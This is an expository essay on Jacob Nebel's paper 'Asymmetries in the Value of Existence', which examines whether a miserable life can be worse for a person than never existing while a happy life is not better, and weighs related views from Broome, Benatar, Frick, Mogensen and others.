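# Jacob Nebel's "Asymmetries in the Value of Existence"

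## What question does Nebel's paper ask, and what answer does it explore?

Jacob Nebel's *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* (2019) is a paper in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices about who will exist and how many people there will be. Nebel asks whether it can be better or worse for a person to exist than never to have existed. He traces the question at least to the Babylonian Talmud, in which two schools of rabbis debate it, vote and decide that never coming into being would have been better for a person. Most modern philosophers think either that existence can be both better and worse for someone than nonexistence, or that it can be neither. Nebel explores the view that a miserable life is worse for the person than never existing, but a happy life is not better.

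### Good lives, bad lives and "better for"

Nebel calls a life good if it is worth living for the person who lives it, and bad if it is worth *not* living. A life can fail to be worth living without being bad, as a life spent wholly unconscious might. The "person" doesn't have to be human. Pummer (2019), in *The Worseness of Nonexistence*, remarks that the idea of well-being applies just as clearly to chickens.

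What is better for a person may not be better overall. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, illustrate "better for" with a guardian angel who cares about only one person. An outcome is better for that person if her angel would prefer it for her sake. Betterness overall ranks whole outcomes, taking into account everyone's interests and perhaps other values. We need a further principle to infer one kind of betterness from the other. A plausible candidate is the person-affecting restriction, on which no outcome is better than another unless there is somebody for whom it is better.

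Arrhenius and Rabinowicz use a simple case to show why Nebel's question matters if we accept the restriction. Suppose people today can leave behind either a future of excellent lives or an equally large future of hellish ones, with different people in each, and the choice doesn't affect people today. If existence is never better or worse for anyone than nonexistence, then neither future is better for anybody. The restriction then implies that the blissful future is not better than the hellish one, which is very hard to believe. The view Nebel explores avoids this result, because the hellish future is worse for its inhabitants than a future without them. But if the hellish lives are replaced with barely good ones, the problem returns, since neither future is better for anyone. Someone who adopts the view would probably have to give up the restriction. Nebel does not discuss this; his paper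 is about value for the person and does not offer a complete ranking of populations.

Nebel needs the notion of incommensurability. Two things are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Suppose a woman could become a midwife or a cellist, and neither life would be better for her than the other. If the two lives were equally good for her, adding one pleasant holiday to the cellist's life would make it better than the midwife's. Many people think it need not, in which case the lives were not equally good to begin with. Nebel, following Rabinowicz, explains the difference in terms of preference: two things are equally good if one ought to be indifferent between them, and incommensurable if it is permissible to prefer either.

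For the same reason, Nebel cannot say that a good life and nonexistence are equally good. If some good life were exactly as good for a person as never existing, then a slightly better life would be better for her than never existing, which the view denies. Nebel adds that no life at all is as good as nonexistence. If a neutral life were as good as nonexistence, every good life would be better than nonexistence.

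### Three views and the procreation asymmetry

Much of the paper's motivation comes from the procreation asymmetry, the view that, other things equal, there is moral reason not to create a bad life but no moral reason to create a good one. Some philosophers, such as Thomas (2019) in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, say instead that we ought to avoid creating bad lives but are not required to create good ones, which leaves room for a weak reason to create them. Nebel means the stronger version, on which making happy people is morally neutral.

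He writes that many people believe this. How many do is disputed. Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears’s ‘The Asymmetry of Population Ethics’*, reports that in an experimental study by Dean Spears nearly three quarters of participants saw a reason to create a person just because her life would be happy. Aaron argues that confounding factors invalidate the study. If he is right, the survey is not evidence for or against the asymmetry.

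The asymmetry is a claim about reasons for action, whereas the views Nebel compares are claims about what is better or worse for the person who would live the life.

| View | A good life, compared with never existing | A bad life, compared with never existing |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric comparativism | Better for the person | Worse for the person |
| Noncomparativism | Neither better nor worse, in any respect | Neither better nor worse, in any respect |
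| Asymmetric comparativism | Incommensurable | Worse for the person |

Nebel objects to both the symmetric comparativists and the noncomparativists. The first group includes Nils Holtug, Melinda Roberts, Matthew Adler, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, and the second includes John Broome, David Heyd and Krister Bykvist.

Nebel argues against symmetric comparativism by imagining that you can create a person with a good life without affecting anyone else. Intuitively, there is some moral reason to do an act that would make things better for the only person it affects. If symmetric comparativism is true, creating this person makes things better for her, so there is some moral reason to create her, and the procreation asymmetry is false. A symmetric comparativist could reply that benefits that come with existence itself give no reasons. But then something other than what is good or bad for the people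 created must explain the asymmetry.

Nebel mentions another cost in a note. Symmetric comparativism makes it very hard to avoid the repugnant conclusion, Derek Parfit's name for the claim that for any population with very high welfare there is a better one in which every life is barely worth living. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, who accept symmetric comparativism, set out the route themselves:

1. Start with a happy population. Make everyone in it a little happier, and add a great many people whose lives are just worth living.
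2. The change is better for the original people. On symmetric comparativism it is also better for the newcomers. An outcome that is better for everyone who would exist in either case seems better overall.
3. Now replace this unequal population with one containing the same people, all at the same level of welfare. Given a reasonable aversion to inequality, some such population is at least as good, and with enough newcomers the common level can be very low.
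4. So a vast population of barely good lives is better than the happy population at the start.

They treat this as a possible reason to resist their own view, but equally as a possible argument for accepting the repugnant conclusion. On asymmetric comparativism, the argument fails at the second step, because coming into existence is not better for the newcomers. Other arguments for the repugnant conclusion may still succeed.

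The objection to noncomparativism starts from a life that contains only suffering. Nebel thinks we would have most reason to prefer, for the person's sake, that she had never lived. He also thinks that whoever created her would wrong her by harming her. He then relies on two principles. The first is that if anyone would have most reason to prefer something for a person's sake, it would have been better for her. The second is that an act can wrong someone by harming her only if acts of that kind normally carry some risk of making her worse off, at some time and in some respect, than some alternative. On noncomparativism, creating a person carries no such risk, because it cannot make her worse off in any respect than not creating her.

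The principle about harm looks easier to resist. A noncomparativist can say that the suffering is *bad* for the person without being *worse* for her than nonexistence, and that causing something bad for her is enough to harm her. Parfit made a similar claim about good lives, that causing someone to exist can be good for her but not better for her. Nebel words his principle carefully because Elizabeth Harman and Seana Shiffrin have described cases in which an act seems to harm someone without leaving her worse off all things considered, though he also points to doubts about such cases. The principle about preference is harder to resist, because anyone who would prefer, for the sufferer's sake, that she had never lived seems already to be comparing her life with her nonexistence.

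Once we allow such preferences, the symmetric and the asymmetric comparativist disagree about what the guardian angel must prefer. Both think that a wretched person's angel ought to prefer that the person had never lived. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find it equally reasonable that a happy person's angel ought to prefer that the person exists. Nebel also ties what is better for someone to what one ought to prefer for her sake, so he needs it to be permissible for the happy person's angel to lack that preference.

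### Why the view has had so little attention

Nebel reports that many people outside population ethics find asymmetric comparativism plausible, but philosophers have hardly discussed it. He suspects they assume that if a good life cannot be better than nonexistence, this must be because a life cannot be compared with nonexistence at all, in which case a bad life cannot be worse either. Arrhenius dismissed the view on this ground in 2009. Nebel tries to explain the asymmetry through the nature of what is good for people. He suggests that everything good for a person is good for her only on some condition that entails that she exists.

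Two better-known positions can look like Nebel's but are more pessimistic. Christoph Fehige holds that a life with no unsatisfied preferences is exactly as good for a person as nonexistence, and that a life with any frustrated preference, which includes every actual life, is worse. David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm. Nebel suggests classing Fehige, and perhaps Benatar, as symmetric comparativists who deny that good lives are possible, since on their views nonexistence is at least as good as every possible life. Nebel accepts that there are good lives, but holds that they are neither better nor worse than nonexistence. Whether he can avoid antinatalism, the view that creating people is wrong or makes things worse even when their lives would be good, is a separate question.

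### Broome's argument and two replies

Broome gives the most influential argument that existence can be neither better nor worse for someone than nonexistence. Suppose it is worse for a woman to live her miserable life than never to have lived. Then, if she had never lived, that would have been better for her. But nothing could have been better for her if she had never existed. So it cannot be worse for her to live. The same argument, with "better" and "worse" exchanged, rules out the claim that a good life is better for someone than nonexistence.

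If Broome's argument is sound, symmetric and asymmetric comparativism are both false. Nebel sets it aside because he wants to address challenges that both noncomparativists and symmetric comparativists could raise, and symmetric comparativists could not raise this one. He is not certain that comparisons between existence and nonexistence are ever true, but Broome's argument does not persuade him. In a companion paper, *An Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* (2019), he argues that it has unacceptable implications for uncertain prospects.

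Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reject Broome's step from "is worse" to "would have been better". "Better for" relates two states of affairs and a person, and the relation holds only if all three exist. States of affairs are abstract and exist whether or not they obtain, whereas a person exists only if she lives. Given that the woman is alive, her life can be worse for her than nonexistence. Had she never lived, the comparison would not have held, because she would not have existed, so nothing absurd follows. But on this view, what is better for someone depends on who happens to exist. If the actual future is empty and the alternative was a future of people in hell, there is nobody for whom the empty future is better. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz therefore loosen the person-affecting restriction to include anyone who would exist if either outcome came about.

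In *Comparing Existence and Non-Existence*, Greaves and Cusbert (2022) think we don't have to accept that consequence. They reconstruct Broome's argument with two premises. The first is that if a comparison can be true at all, it would be true whichever of the two outcomes came about. The second is that nothing is better for a person who does not exist. They then imagine Connie, who does not exist but might have. Her welfare is 20 in one possible world and 10 in another. Both comparativists and noncomparativists want to say that the world with 20 is better for her. By the second premise it is not, because Connie does not exist. And if comparisons of this kind are true in every world or in none, which Greaves and Cusbert take to be the natural thought behind the first premise, then the world with 20 would not be better for Connie even if she were living in it. The same goes for everyone whose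 existence is not necessary. No world would be better than any other for any of us, which is absurd, so noncomparativists have to reject a premise too.

Greaves and Cusbert reject the premise about existence. On their account, to say that one world is better for Connie than another is to compare two *lives*, meaning the way things would go for her in each. One way things can go for a person is that she is never born, which they call a null life. Lives in this sense are properties, so they are available to compare whether or not the person exists. How a null life ranks against the others is a question about value that metaphysics cannot answer, and they lean different ways on it. Nothing in their scheme favours symmetry. One could rank the null life above every bad life and hold it incommensurable with every good one, which would yield asymmetric comparativism.

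A noncomparativist may instead argue more simply that one outcome is better for a person than another only if she has more welfare in it, and that she has no level of welfare, not even zero, in an outcome where she does not exist. Greaves and Cusbert reply that this begs the question, since any comparativist already denies one premise or the other. That seems right, but it gives neither side an advantage.

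### What Nebel is trying to do

Nebel calls his aim "explanatory, not dialectical". He doubts that any valid argument leads to asymmetric comparativism from premises that an unsympathetic reader would independently accept. He wants to show how the view *could* be true, because only then can anyone weigh it properly against the two standard views. The paper won't force readers to change their minds if they feel no pull towards the procreation asymmetry and are content to say that a life of pure suffering is bad for its subject but no worse than nonexistence. Nebel's explanation has to show why a good life is no better than nonexistence without also implying that a bad life is no worse.

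## How could a bad life be worse than nonexistence if a good life is not better?

Nebel starts with people who already exist. He describes an asymmetry in how bad or good it is to die very early, and explains it by the idea that most good things are good for us only under certain conditions. He then extends this explanation to people who never exist.

### Ziggy, Addie and the asteroid

Suppose an asteroid may hit the earth tomorrow and kill everyone at once. Ziggy is a newly conceived zygote, and Addie is twenty. (Readers who doubt that a zygote is a human being can imagine Ziggy as a newborn.) If the asteroid misses, both will live happily to eighty. Many people think the impact would be worse for Addie, although Ziggy would lose twenty more happy years. Now suppose both would instead suffer without relief until they die at eighty. The impact would then be good for both, and Nebel thinks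 it would clearly be better for Ziggy, because it would spare him twenty more years of misery than Addie.

Nebel calls this pair of judgements the early death asymmetry. The judgement about happy lives is controversial, and he invites readers who reject it to treat the discussion as an account of what might be true if the judgement were correct.

Jeff McMahan's theory of time-relative interests is the leading explanation of the judgement about happy lives. It weights the value of a person's future by the strength of the psychological links between her present and future selves. Ziggy has no such links, so he has little or no interest now in his happy future. But the same weighting applies to suffering. Addie has much stronger links, so she would have a greater interest in escaping a miserable future, and the theory implies that her death would be better than Ziggy's. McMahan has since added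 a separate principle that we have reason to spare a being future suffering even if it has no present interest in avoiding it, but a weaker reason, or none, to provide future goods. Adding this principle accounts for both judgements, but only by assuming a further asymmetry.

Early death bears on nonexistence because we can imagine the death coming earlier and earlier. If losing a happy future is less bad for a newborn than for an adult, even less bad for a late fetus, and hardly bad for a zygote, we would naturally expect that never starting a happy life is not bad at all. If a life is miserable, an earlier death is better. Nebel thinks it would be somewhat strange if it were better for someone to live as little of her life as possible, but not better for her to live none of it. He offers this as motivation rather than proof.

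### Conditional desires

We want some things only on a condition. Most of us want a cavity filled if we are still alive next week, but do not want it filled if we are dead. A conditional desire has an object (the thing wanted) and a condition. It is satisfied if both hold, frustrated if the condition holds and the object does not, and cancelled if the condition does not hold. Suppose you want to scratch your nose if it itches:

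| | You scratch it | You do not scratch it |
|---|---|---|
| Your nose itches | Satisfied | Frustrated |
| Your nose does not itch | Cancelled | Cancelled |

Nebel links conditional desires to preferences. If you rationally want p on the condition that q, then, other things equal, you prefer "if q then p" to be true rather than false. In standard logic, this conditional is false only when q is true and p is false, which is when the desire is frustrated. It is true when the desire is satisfied, and also when the desire is cancelled because q is false. Nebel concludes that you must prefer both satisfaction and cancellation to frustration. For example, you should prefer having no itch to having an itch you cannot scratch.

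The rule does not rank satisfying a conditional desire against having it cancelled. You can want to scratch any itch you have without wishing for an itch. Likewise, a parent may want her children to inherit her house if she dies next week, but she need not prefer dying and leaving them the house to staying alive. Nebel argues that if satisfaction always had to rank above cancellation, conditional desires would differ little from unconditional ones.

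The words "other things equal" set aside how you independently feel about the condition. In Dorothy Edgington's example, someone has a small chance of winning a prize and wants you to tell Fred straight away if she wins. She would not be sorry if the conditional turned out to be false, because she would still have won.

### From preference to value

Nebel links what is good for a person to what we ought to want for her sake, just as he links what is better for her to what we ought to prefer. So p is good for her on the condition that q if and only if we ought to want p, for her sake, on the condition that q. Conditional goods are therefore like conditional desires, in that satisfaction and cancellation are both better for her than frustration.

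On this account, satisfaction and cancellation are incommensurable. We may prefer either for her sake, so neither is better for her, and they are not equally good by Rabinowicz's test.

A conditional good does not by itself require us to prefer satisfaction to cancellation, but something else might, so Nebel says at this stage only that satisfaction *need not* be better. To conclude that a good life *is not* better than nonexistence, he has to rule out any other good that could make it better. He therefore needs a claim about everything that is good for a person.

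### Goods that depend on maturity

Nebel needs only a claim about most goods to explain the early death asymmetry. He suggests that most of the important goods are good for a person only if that person meets some condition, which mature human beings normally meet and very young ones do not. He defends this claim under several theories of what makes a life go well.

On one theory, our lives go better when we get what we want. Derek Parfit imagined a harmless, free drug whose only effect is to make you want more of it. Once you have the desire, satisfying it may be better for you than having it frustrated. But acquiring and satisfying the desire seems no better for you than never having had it. Nebel infers that satisfying a desire is good for you on the condition that you have the desire at some time. Newborns do not yet have plans or ambitions, so their deaths do not frustrate any.

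Perfectionists hold that a good life consists in exercising the capacities characteristic of one's kind, such as reasoning. Using such capacities well may be good for a being that has them, even if acquiring them in order to use them would not be. We do not pity simpler animals for lacking human powers. The same may hold for sophisticated pleasures, such as that of solving a hard puzzle, and for knowledge and friendship. Perhaps knowing something is good for you only if you have wondered about it, and having friends is good for you only if you are able to love.

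If this is right, Ziggy's death cancels most of these goods, whereas Addie's death frustrates many of them. Suppose their futures would have been happy. Ziggy gets cancellation instead of satisfaction, which is no worse for him, while Addie gets frustration instead of satisfaction, which is worse for her. If their futures would have been miserable, Ziggy escapes a long life of frustration altogether, and Addie escapes a shorter stretch of it. (In summing up, Nebel writes that very early deaths which prevent miserable lives are "worse" than the deaths of older people. The argument requires "better".)

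The claim covers only most goods because simple pleasures may be an exception, and Ziggy may lose more of those than Addie. The claim also doesn't imply that every early death is harmless. When a child who would have become a great musician dies, she already has the capacity to acquire musical talent, and her death frustrates that capacity.

### Goods that depend on existence

Nebel then generalises, proposing that everything good for a person is good for her only on some condition that entails that she exists. The condition can be much weaker than maturity. A perfectionist may think that reasoning well is good for any member of a rational species, including a zygote, but the condition is then membership of that species, and only something that exists can be a member. For a desire theorist, the condition can be that the person has any desires at all.

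Nebel claims that pleasure is only conditionally good for a person. We ought to want her to have pleasure *if* she exists, and her nonexistence does not frustrate that desire. This claim goes beyond the truism that a person who never exists gets no pleasure. Someone could accept the truism and still think pleasure is *unconditionally* good for her, in which case we ought to prefer, for her sake, that she exists and enjoys it.

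Asymmetric comparativism follows in a few steps:

1. If a person never exists, no condition that entails her existence holds, so everything that could have been good for her is cancelled.
2. A good life satisfies such goods. Satisfaction is no better than cancellation, so the life is in no respect better for her than nonexistence, and therefore not better overall.
3. A purely miserable life frustrates such goods and satisfies none. Frustration is worse than cancellation, so the life is worse for her than nonexistence.

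Most miserable lives contain some good things. Suppose one life has decades of agony and a few pleasant afternoons, and another has only a brief, mild pain and nothing good. The second life is better than the first, but it is purely bad and so worse than nonexistence. Nonexistence must therefore be better than the first life too. Nebel thinks we can find such a comparison for every bad life. The same argument doesn't work for a good life that contains some bad things, because no purely bad life is better than it.

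### Must cancellation be better than frustration?

The argument that a bad life is worse than nonexistence works only if cancelling a desire is better than frustrating it. Nebel derives that ranking from the preference for the conditional "if q then p", but it may not follow. The conditional is true if the desire is either satisfied or cancelled, so someone could prefer the conditional to frustration because she ranks satisfaction so highly, without ranking cancellation above frustration.

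Suppose a woman says that if she reads a novel tonight, she would like it to be *Middlemarch*. Reading *Emma* would frustrate this desire, and reading nothing would cancel it. Even if she has no independent wish to read or not to read, it is not obvious that she must prefer reading nothing to reading *Emma*, since she may only be ranking novels. Nebel allows that several attitudes may count as "conditional desires", so he can reply that he means a different one. But then we need a reason to think that concern for a person takes the form of the conditional desire he describes.

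An itch you cannot scratch is unpleasant, which is already a reason to prefer not having it, so the itching nose does not settle the matter. In *Asymmetries of Value-Based Reasons*, Li discusses a version of Parfit's drug that removes this complication. If Mary tries a certain drug, she will want it intensely every morning. She has a reason not to try it if her dealer has no supply she can afford, but an unlimited free supply would not by itself give her a reason to try it. Li stipulates that the frustrated desire would cause Mary no displeasure, and still thinks she has a reason to avoid it. This is better evidence for Nebel than the itch, but it is still an intuition, and Li grants that others may reasonably disagree.

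Bader, in *The asymmetry*, starts from much the same idea as Nebel but reaches noncomparativism. He too holds that a person's well-being is good only on the condition that she exists. However, he thinks the notion of goodness doesn't apply when that condition fails. Nonexistence therefore has no value for her, not even zero, and we cannot rank something that has a value against something that lacks one. A happy life is better for her than a miserable one, but neither is better or worse for her than nonexistence.

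Bader therefore needs another explanation of why we should not create miserable lives. He considers a life that gets steadily worse, so that every shorter version of it is better than the longer ones. As we shorten it, we approach the case in which nobody lives it. Someone who could choose any length would end up not creating the life. From this, Bader argues that a requirement that our actions be consistent gives us a reason not to create it. We can say that it would have been better for the person if her life had ended sooner, however soon it did end, but not that it would have been better for her never to have lived.

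Nebel finds it strange to stop there. Bader can reply that nonexistence isn't a very short life, and that a trend among lives need not extend to nonexistence. Conditional goodness alone doesn't settle which of them is right. Nebel's view draws support from the judgement that we ought to prefer, for a wretched person's sake, that she had never lived. But he already used that judgement in his case against noncomparativism, so the theory of conditional goods explains it without adding much independent support.

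Lohmar raises a broader objection in *The Problem with Evaluating the Comparative Prudential Value of Procreation Asymmetrically*. He is responding to David Benatar, but he means the argument to apply to any asymmetry of this kind. He thinks that how two states compare for a person must depend on how good each is for her in itself. If nonexistence is neutral, a bad life is worse than nonexistence and a good life is better. If nonexistence has no value at all, we can make neither comparison. Nebel has to deny that comparisons work this way. On his account, they depend on what we ought to prefer for someone's sake, not on subtracting one quantity of value from another. The drawback is that a life can be very good for a person, and nonexistence not good for her at all, without the life being better for her than nonexistence.

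### Can a hedonist accept it?

Simple hedonism, on which pleasure is the only good and every pleasure counts, fits poorly with the claim about maturity. Death deprives a zygote of more future pleasure than it does an adult, so a simple hedonist should think the zygote's death is worse. Nebel expects simple hedonists to reject the early death asymmetry anyway, and would take it as some confirmation if the maturity claim and the asymmetry have to be accepted or rejected together.

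Nebel thinks hedonists could more easily accept that all goods depend on existence. Pleasure may be good only for things that are or have been conscious. That would explain why we do not regret, for a rock's sake, that it feels no pleasure. But a hedonist could instead say that a rock has no sake for which to regret anything, and go on treating pleasure as an unconditional good for any possible person.

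A hedonist who does accept the condition faces another difficulty. In Nebel's scheme, the bad things in a life are frustrated goods. Suppose someone is conscious for a while but feels neither pleasure nor pain. The condition for pleasure to be good for her holds, but she has no pleasure, so that good is frustrated. If pleasure is the only good, her life is worse than nonexistence, though it hardly seems worth *not* living. The hedonist could add freedom from pain as a second conditional good, which her life satisfies. Her life would then contain both satisfaction and frustration, and we would need a further account of how such mixed lives compare with nonexistence.

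### From value to reasons

The procreation asymmetry is about moral reasons, so asymmetric comparativism does not yield it by itself. Nebel says only that his view is compatible with the neutrality of creating good lives. To derive the asymmetry, we need to add something like the premises that we have a reason not to do what would be worse for someone, and that a person's welfare gives us a reason to create her only if existing would be better for her.

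The part about creating someone is harder to defend. Even if a good life is not better for a person than nonexistence, it may still be *good* for her, and some people will think this is reason enough to create her. Bader sees that he needs an argument against such reasons, and Nebel needs one too.

According to Li's principle, the fact that an act would make things worse if we did it is a reason against it, but the fact that an act would make things better if we did it is a reason for it only if the act is in fact better. Li designed it for theories on which the ranking of outcomes depends on which outcome comes about, so that creating a happy person is better if we do it but not if we don't. Nebel can use a simpler principle, because on his view existing would not be better for the happy person even if we created her.

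Johann Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, places the condition in our reasons instead of in what is good for people. He proposes that we have a moral reason to ensure that if we create a new person, her life is at least worth living. If we know that her life would be miserable whatever we did, we can comply only by not creating her. If her life would be happy, we comply whether or not we create her. Aaron (2022), in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*, explains that the asymmetry arises because only one combination of truth values for a conditional's two parts makes it false, while several make it true.

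Nebel and Frick rely on the same feature of conditionals, but Frick does not think that a miserable life is worse for a person than nonexistence. He holds that one outcome can be better or worse for someone than another only if she exists in both. In his view, the reason not to create a miserable person comes from a moral standard that her life would fail to meet. Similarly, he says, we have a reason not to make a promise we will break, but no reason to make one just because we will keep it.

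Richard Chappell objects that Frick assumes the asymmetry from the start. If a possible person's suffering can count against creating her, her happiness should be able to count in favour. Chappell adds that a reason to make "if we create her, her life is worth living" true is just a reason to avoid creating her with a life that is not worth living. On his view, making a promise can turn out badly if we break it, but keeping it only returns us to neutral. He thinks it is disrespectful to regard people as we regard promises, as if their existence could be morally bad but never morally good.

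The charge of building in the asymmetry is less serious for Nebel, who does not claim to derive his view from premises that opponents accept. But he still needs to answer the underlying challenge. His examples show that some desires leave us free to prefer cancellation to satisfaction, but they don't show that our concern for a possible person should be like those desires. The complaint about disrespect applies only in part. On Nebel's view, a life can be worse for a person than nonexistence but never better for her. He does not deny, however, that good lives are good for people, and his view leaves open whether a happy person's existence makes the world better in some way other than being better for her.

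The account also doesn't address a familiar problem about choosing whom to create. Suppose a woman can have either a child who will live thirty happy years or a different child who will live seventy. Most people think that if she has a child, she has a reason to have the second. On asymmetric comparativism, neither life is better or worse for the child who would live it than never existing, so neither choice is worse for either child. A symmetric comparativist can at least say that the second child would gain more from existing.

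Frick adds a requirement for such cases that if we are going to create someone, we have a reason to create the person whose life would go better. Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, appeals instead to the misfortune of unfulfilled potential. On this view, the child who dies at thirty falls further short of what a human life can be, so we have a stronger reason not to create her. One could borrow this idea by treating the fulfilment of human potential as a conditional good, which the shorter life frustrates more. But a life of seventy happy years also falls short of the best possible human life, so it too would be worse than nonexistence in at least one respect.

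## Does the view condemn having children, and is it consistent?

If every actual life is worse than nonexistence in at least one respect and better in none, it may seem that nobody should have children. Nebel considers this charge of antinatalism in three kinds of case:

1. We could create many people, all of them happy except one, whose life would fall just short of being worth living. This would be worse for the unhappy person and better for no one.
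2. We could create one person whose life would almost certainly be wonderful but might be bad. This might turn out worse for her and could not turn out better.
3. We could create one person whose life would be good but would contain some bad things. On Nebel's account, the bad things make her life worse than nonexistence in some respects, and the good things don't make it better in any.

In each case we affect nobody else, and the act seems permissible, at least if the first group contains enough happy people. The third case covers practically every happy person who has ever lived. Nebel adds that his account of early death could face a similar objection. Ziggy's happy future would contain some frustrations, so it might seem better for him to die tomorrow.

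### Pseudodominance

One option weakly dominates another if it is better on some dimension and at least as good on all the others. Nebel says that an option *pseudodominates* another if it is better on some dimension and *not worse* on any other. The two relations differ when there is incommensurability, because one option can then be not worse than another without being at least as good.

In the first case, the dimensions are different people's interests. In the second, they are the ways the world might turn out, and in the third, they are aspects of one person's good. Creating no one pseudodominates creating someone in all three cases. The objection assumes that a pseudodominated option must be worse or impermissible.

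Nebel replies that pseudodominance can run in a circle. Suppose three people, i, j and k, might exist. The numbers are levels of welfare, and Ω stands for nonexistence:

| | i | j | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | Ω |
| B | 6 | Ω | 5 |
| C | Ω | 5 | 6 |

B is better than A for i. j and k each have a good life in one of these outcomes and no life in the other, so neither outcome is worse for them. B therefore pseudodominates A. C pseudodominates B because it is better for k, and A pseudodominates C because it is better for j. If pseudodominated options were always worse, A would be worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. If they were always impermissible, anyone choosing among the three would have to act wrongly. Nebel thinks both results are impossible, though Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have argued that "better than" can form cycles.

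Nebel's example refutes the general principle, but an antinatalist needs only a narrower one. At each step of the cycle, one person disappears, another appears, and a third gets a better life, whereas having children only adds people. So an antinatalist could claim that *adding people* makes an outcome worse if it is worse for someone and better for no one. The example doesn't refute this principle, which can't produce a cycle because the worse outcome always contains more people than the better one.

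### Adding a bad life and a good one

Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, gives an argument that does reach the narrower principle. He assumes a version of the procreation asymmetry about the value of outcomes: adding a bad life makes an outcome worse in one respect, and adding good lives makes it neither better nor worse. He then compares three outcomes:

| | First person | Second person | Third person |
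|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 5 | Ω | Ω |
| Two modest lives | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One bad life, one very good | 5 | −1 | 5 |

1. The outcome with one bad life and one very good life is better than the outcome with two modest lives. The same people exist in both, and the third person gains more than the second loses.
2. Adding no one is not better than adding two modest lives, because both of those lives are good.
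3. Suppose adding no one were better than adding the bad life and the very good one. Then it would also be better than adding the two modest lives, which contradicts the second step.

So it is not better to add no one than to add a bad life together with a very good one.

Mogensen adapts this argument from Broome (2005), who imagines in *Should We Value Population?* that we add a woman with a good life while making an existing man worse off. By similar reasoning, the result need not be worse than the original outcome, even though it combines a loss with a supposedly neutral addition. Broome finds this unacceptable because he thinks something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall, so he concludes that adding good lives isn't neutral. Mogensen replies that anyone who accepts the asymmetry already has strong reason to reject Broome's principle, so critics can't use it to derive antinatalism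 from the asymmetry. This reply won't persuade someone who is more certain of the principle than of the asymmetry.

One could also deny the first step. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness for one person can make up for another person's bad life will prefer the two modest lives. But asymmetric comparativism does not include this view about trade-offs between people.

Nebel admits he has not supplied a complete theory that avoids antinatalism, but he mentions candidates in a note. One comes from Wlodek Rabinowicz, who defends the neutrality of adding good lives in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009). On this theory, we pick a critical level of welfare, subtract it from each person's welfare, and add up the results. One population is better than another only if it has the higher total at every critical level within a range. Nebel suggests a range that includes every level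 from zero upwards.

In Mogensen's example, adding two people with welfare levels of −1 and 5 raises the total by 4 if the critical level is 0 but lowers it by 2 if the critical level is 3, so the addition makes things neither better nor worse. Adding only the person at −1 makes things worse because it lowers the total at every critical level. In general, adding a group makes things worse only if its members' combined welfare is negative, so adding one slightly unhappy person along with many happy ones doesn't make things worse.

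An act can still be wrong without making the outcome worse. Nebel thinks that creating a miserable person wrongs her by harming her. The unhappy person in his first case could complain that nobody would have been worse off if the whole group had never existed. A theory that treated her complaint as decisive would be consistent, and it would forbid creating almost any large group of people. Asymmetric comparativists can reject such a theory, but they would need to explain why her complaint can be outweighed.

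### Benatar's argument

David Benatar reasons much as the objector does in Nebel's third case, but he accepts the conclusion. He claims that pain is bad, that pleasure is good, that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, and that the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. As Lohmar explains, the claims about absence are comparative, meaning that never existing is better than existing with respect to pain and not worse with respect to pleasure. Since every actual life contains some pain, Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm.

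Benatar supports these claims by arguing that they explain attitudes we already have. For example, we can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that we created her, but we can't regret for a child's sake that we never created her. We are sad for people who suffer in distant lands, but we don't mourn the happy people who might have lived on an empty island.

Mogensen applies his argument to a single person, Davina, who might live for two periods. In one possible life she has a welfare of 1 in each period and never suffers, and in another she has 5 in the first period and −1 in the second. Benatar says that a life without anything bad would be no worse for her than never existing. The life with some suffering seems better for her than the painless one. If nonexistence were better than the life with some suffering, it would also be better than the painless life, which Benatar denies. So Benatar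 should not conclude that any suffering makes a life worse than nonexistence.

Nebel can use this argument too. In it, we look for a less good life that is purely good, just as he looks for a better life that is purely bad when he discusses bad lives that contain some good things. The argument works only if there is such a purely good life. But if we counted every failure to fulfil one's potential as a frustrated good, perhaps no human life would be purely good. That is a reason for Nebel not to borrow Aaron's idea about unfulfilled potential in this form.

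The argument also applies to the uncertain life in Nebel's second case. Suppose a child has a 99% chance of a life at 100 and a 1% chance of a life at −10. For her sake, this prospect seems better than a guaranteed life at 1, which is barely good. If nonexistence is not better for her than the guaranteed life, it is not better for her than the risky prospect either.

These arguments imply that nonexistence isn't better than a good life with some suffering, but they don't explain why the suffering doesn't make nonexistence better. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, offers an explanation on which pain is bad unconditionally, but pleasure has value only if the person exists at some time. The standards for comparing the outcomes therefore depend on which outcome comes about. If Jane exists, her pleasure counts and outweighs her pain, so her happy life ranks above nonexistence. If she never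 exists, only the pain counts, so nonexistence ranks above the happy life. Draper sees no reason to privilege either set of standards and concludes that the two outcomes are incomparable. A miserable life is worse than nonexistence because it ranks lower by both sets of standards.

### Better overall, but better in no respect?

Nebel denies that a life must be worse than nonexistence if it is worse in some respects and better in none. But he does infer that, because a good life is better than nonexistence in no respect, it is not better overall. His other work might seem to cast doubt on this inference.

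Nebel (2019), in *A fixed-population problem for the person-affecting restriction*, argues that one outcome can be better than another without being better for anyone, even when the same people exist in both. Suppose the lives of a great philosopher and a great artist are incommensurable, and that having asthma makes either life slightly worse, but not worse than the other. Cat and Dana are identical twins:

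| | Cat | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Philosopher with asthma | Artist with asthma |
| Swapped | Artist with asthma | Philosopher with asthma |
| Improved | Artist without asthma | Philosopher without asthma |

The original and swapped outcomes seem equally good, since they contain the same lives and neither twin is better off than the other. The improved outcome is better than the swapped one because it is better for both twins, so it must also be better than the original. But it is not better than the original for Cat or for Dana, because each twin's two lives are incommensurable. Nebel prefers to give up the person-affecting restriction, though he allows that its defenders could instead deny that the original and swapped outcomes are equally good.

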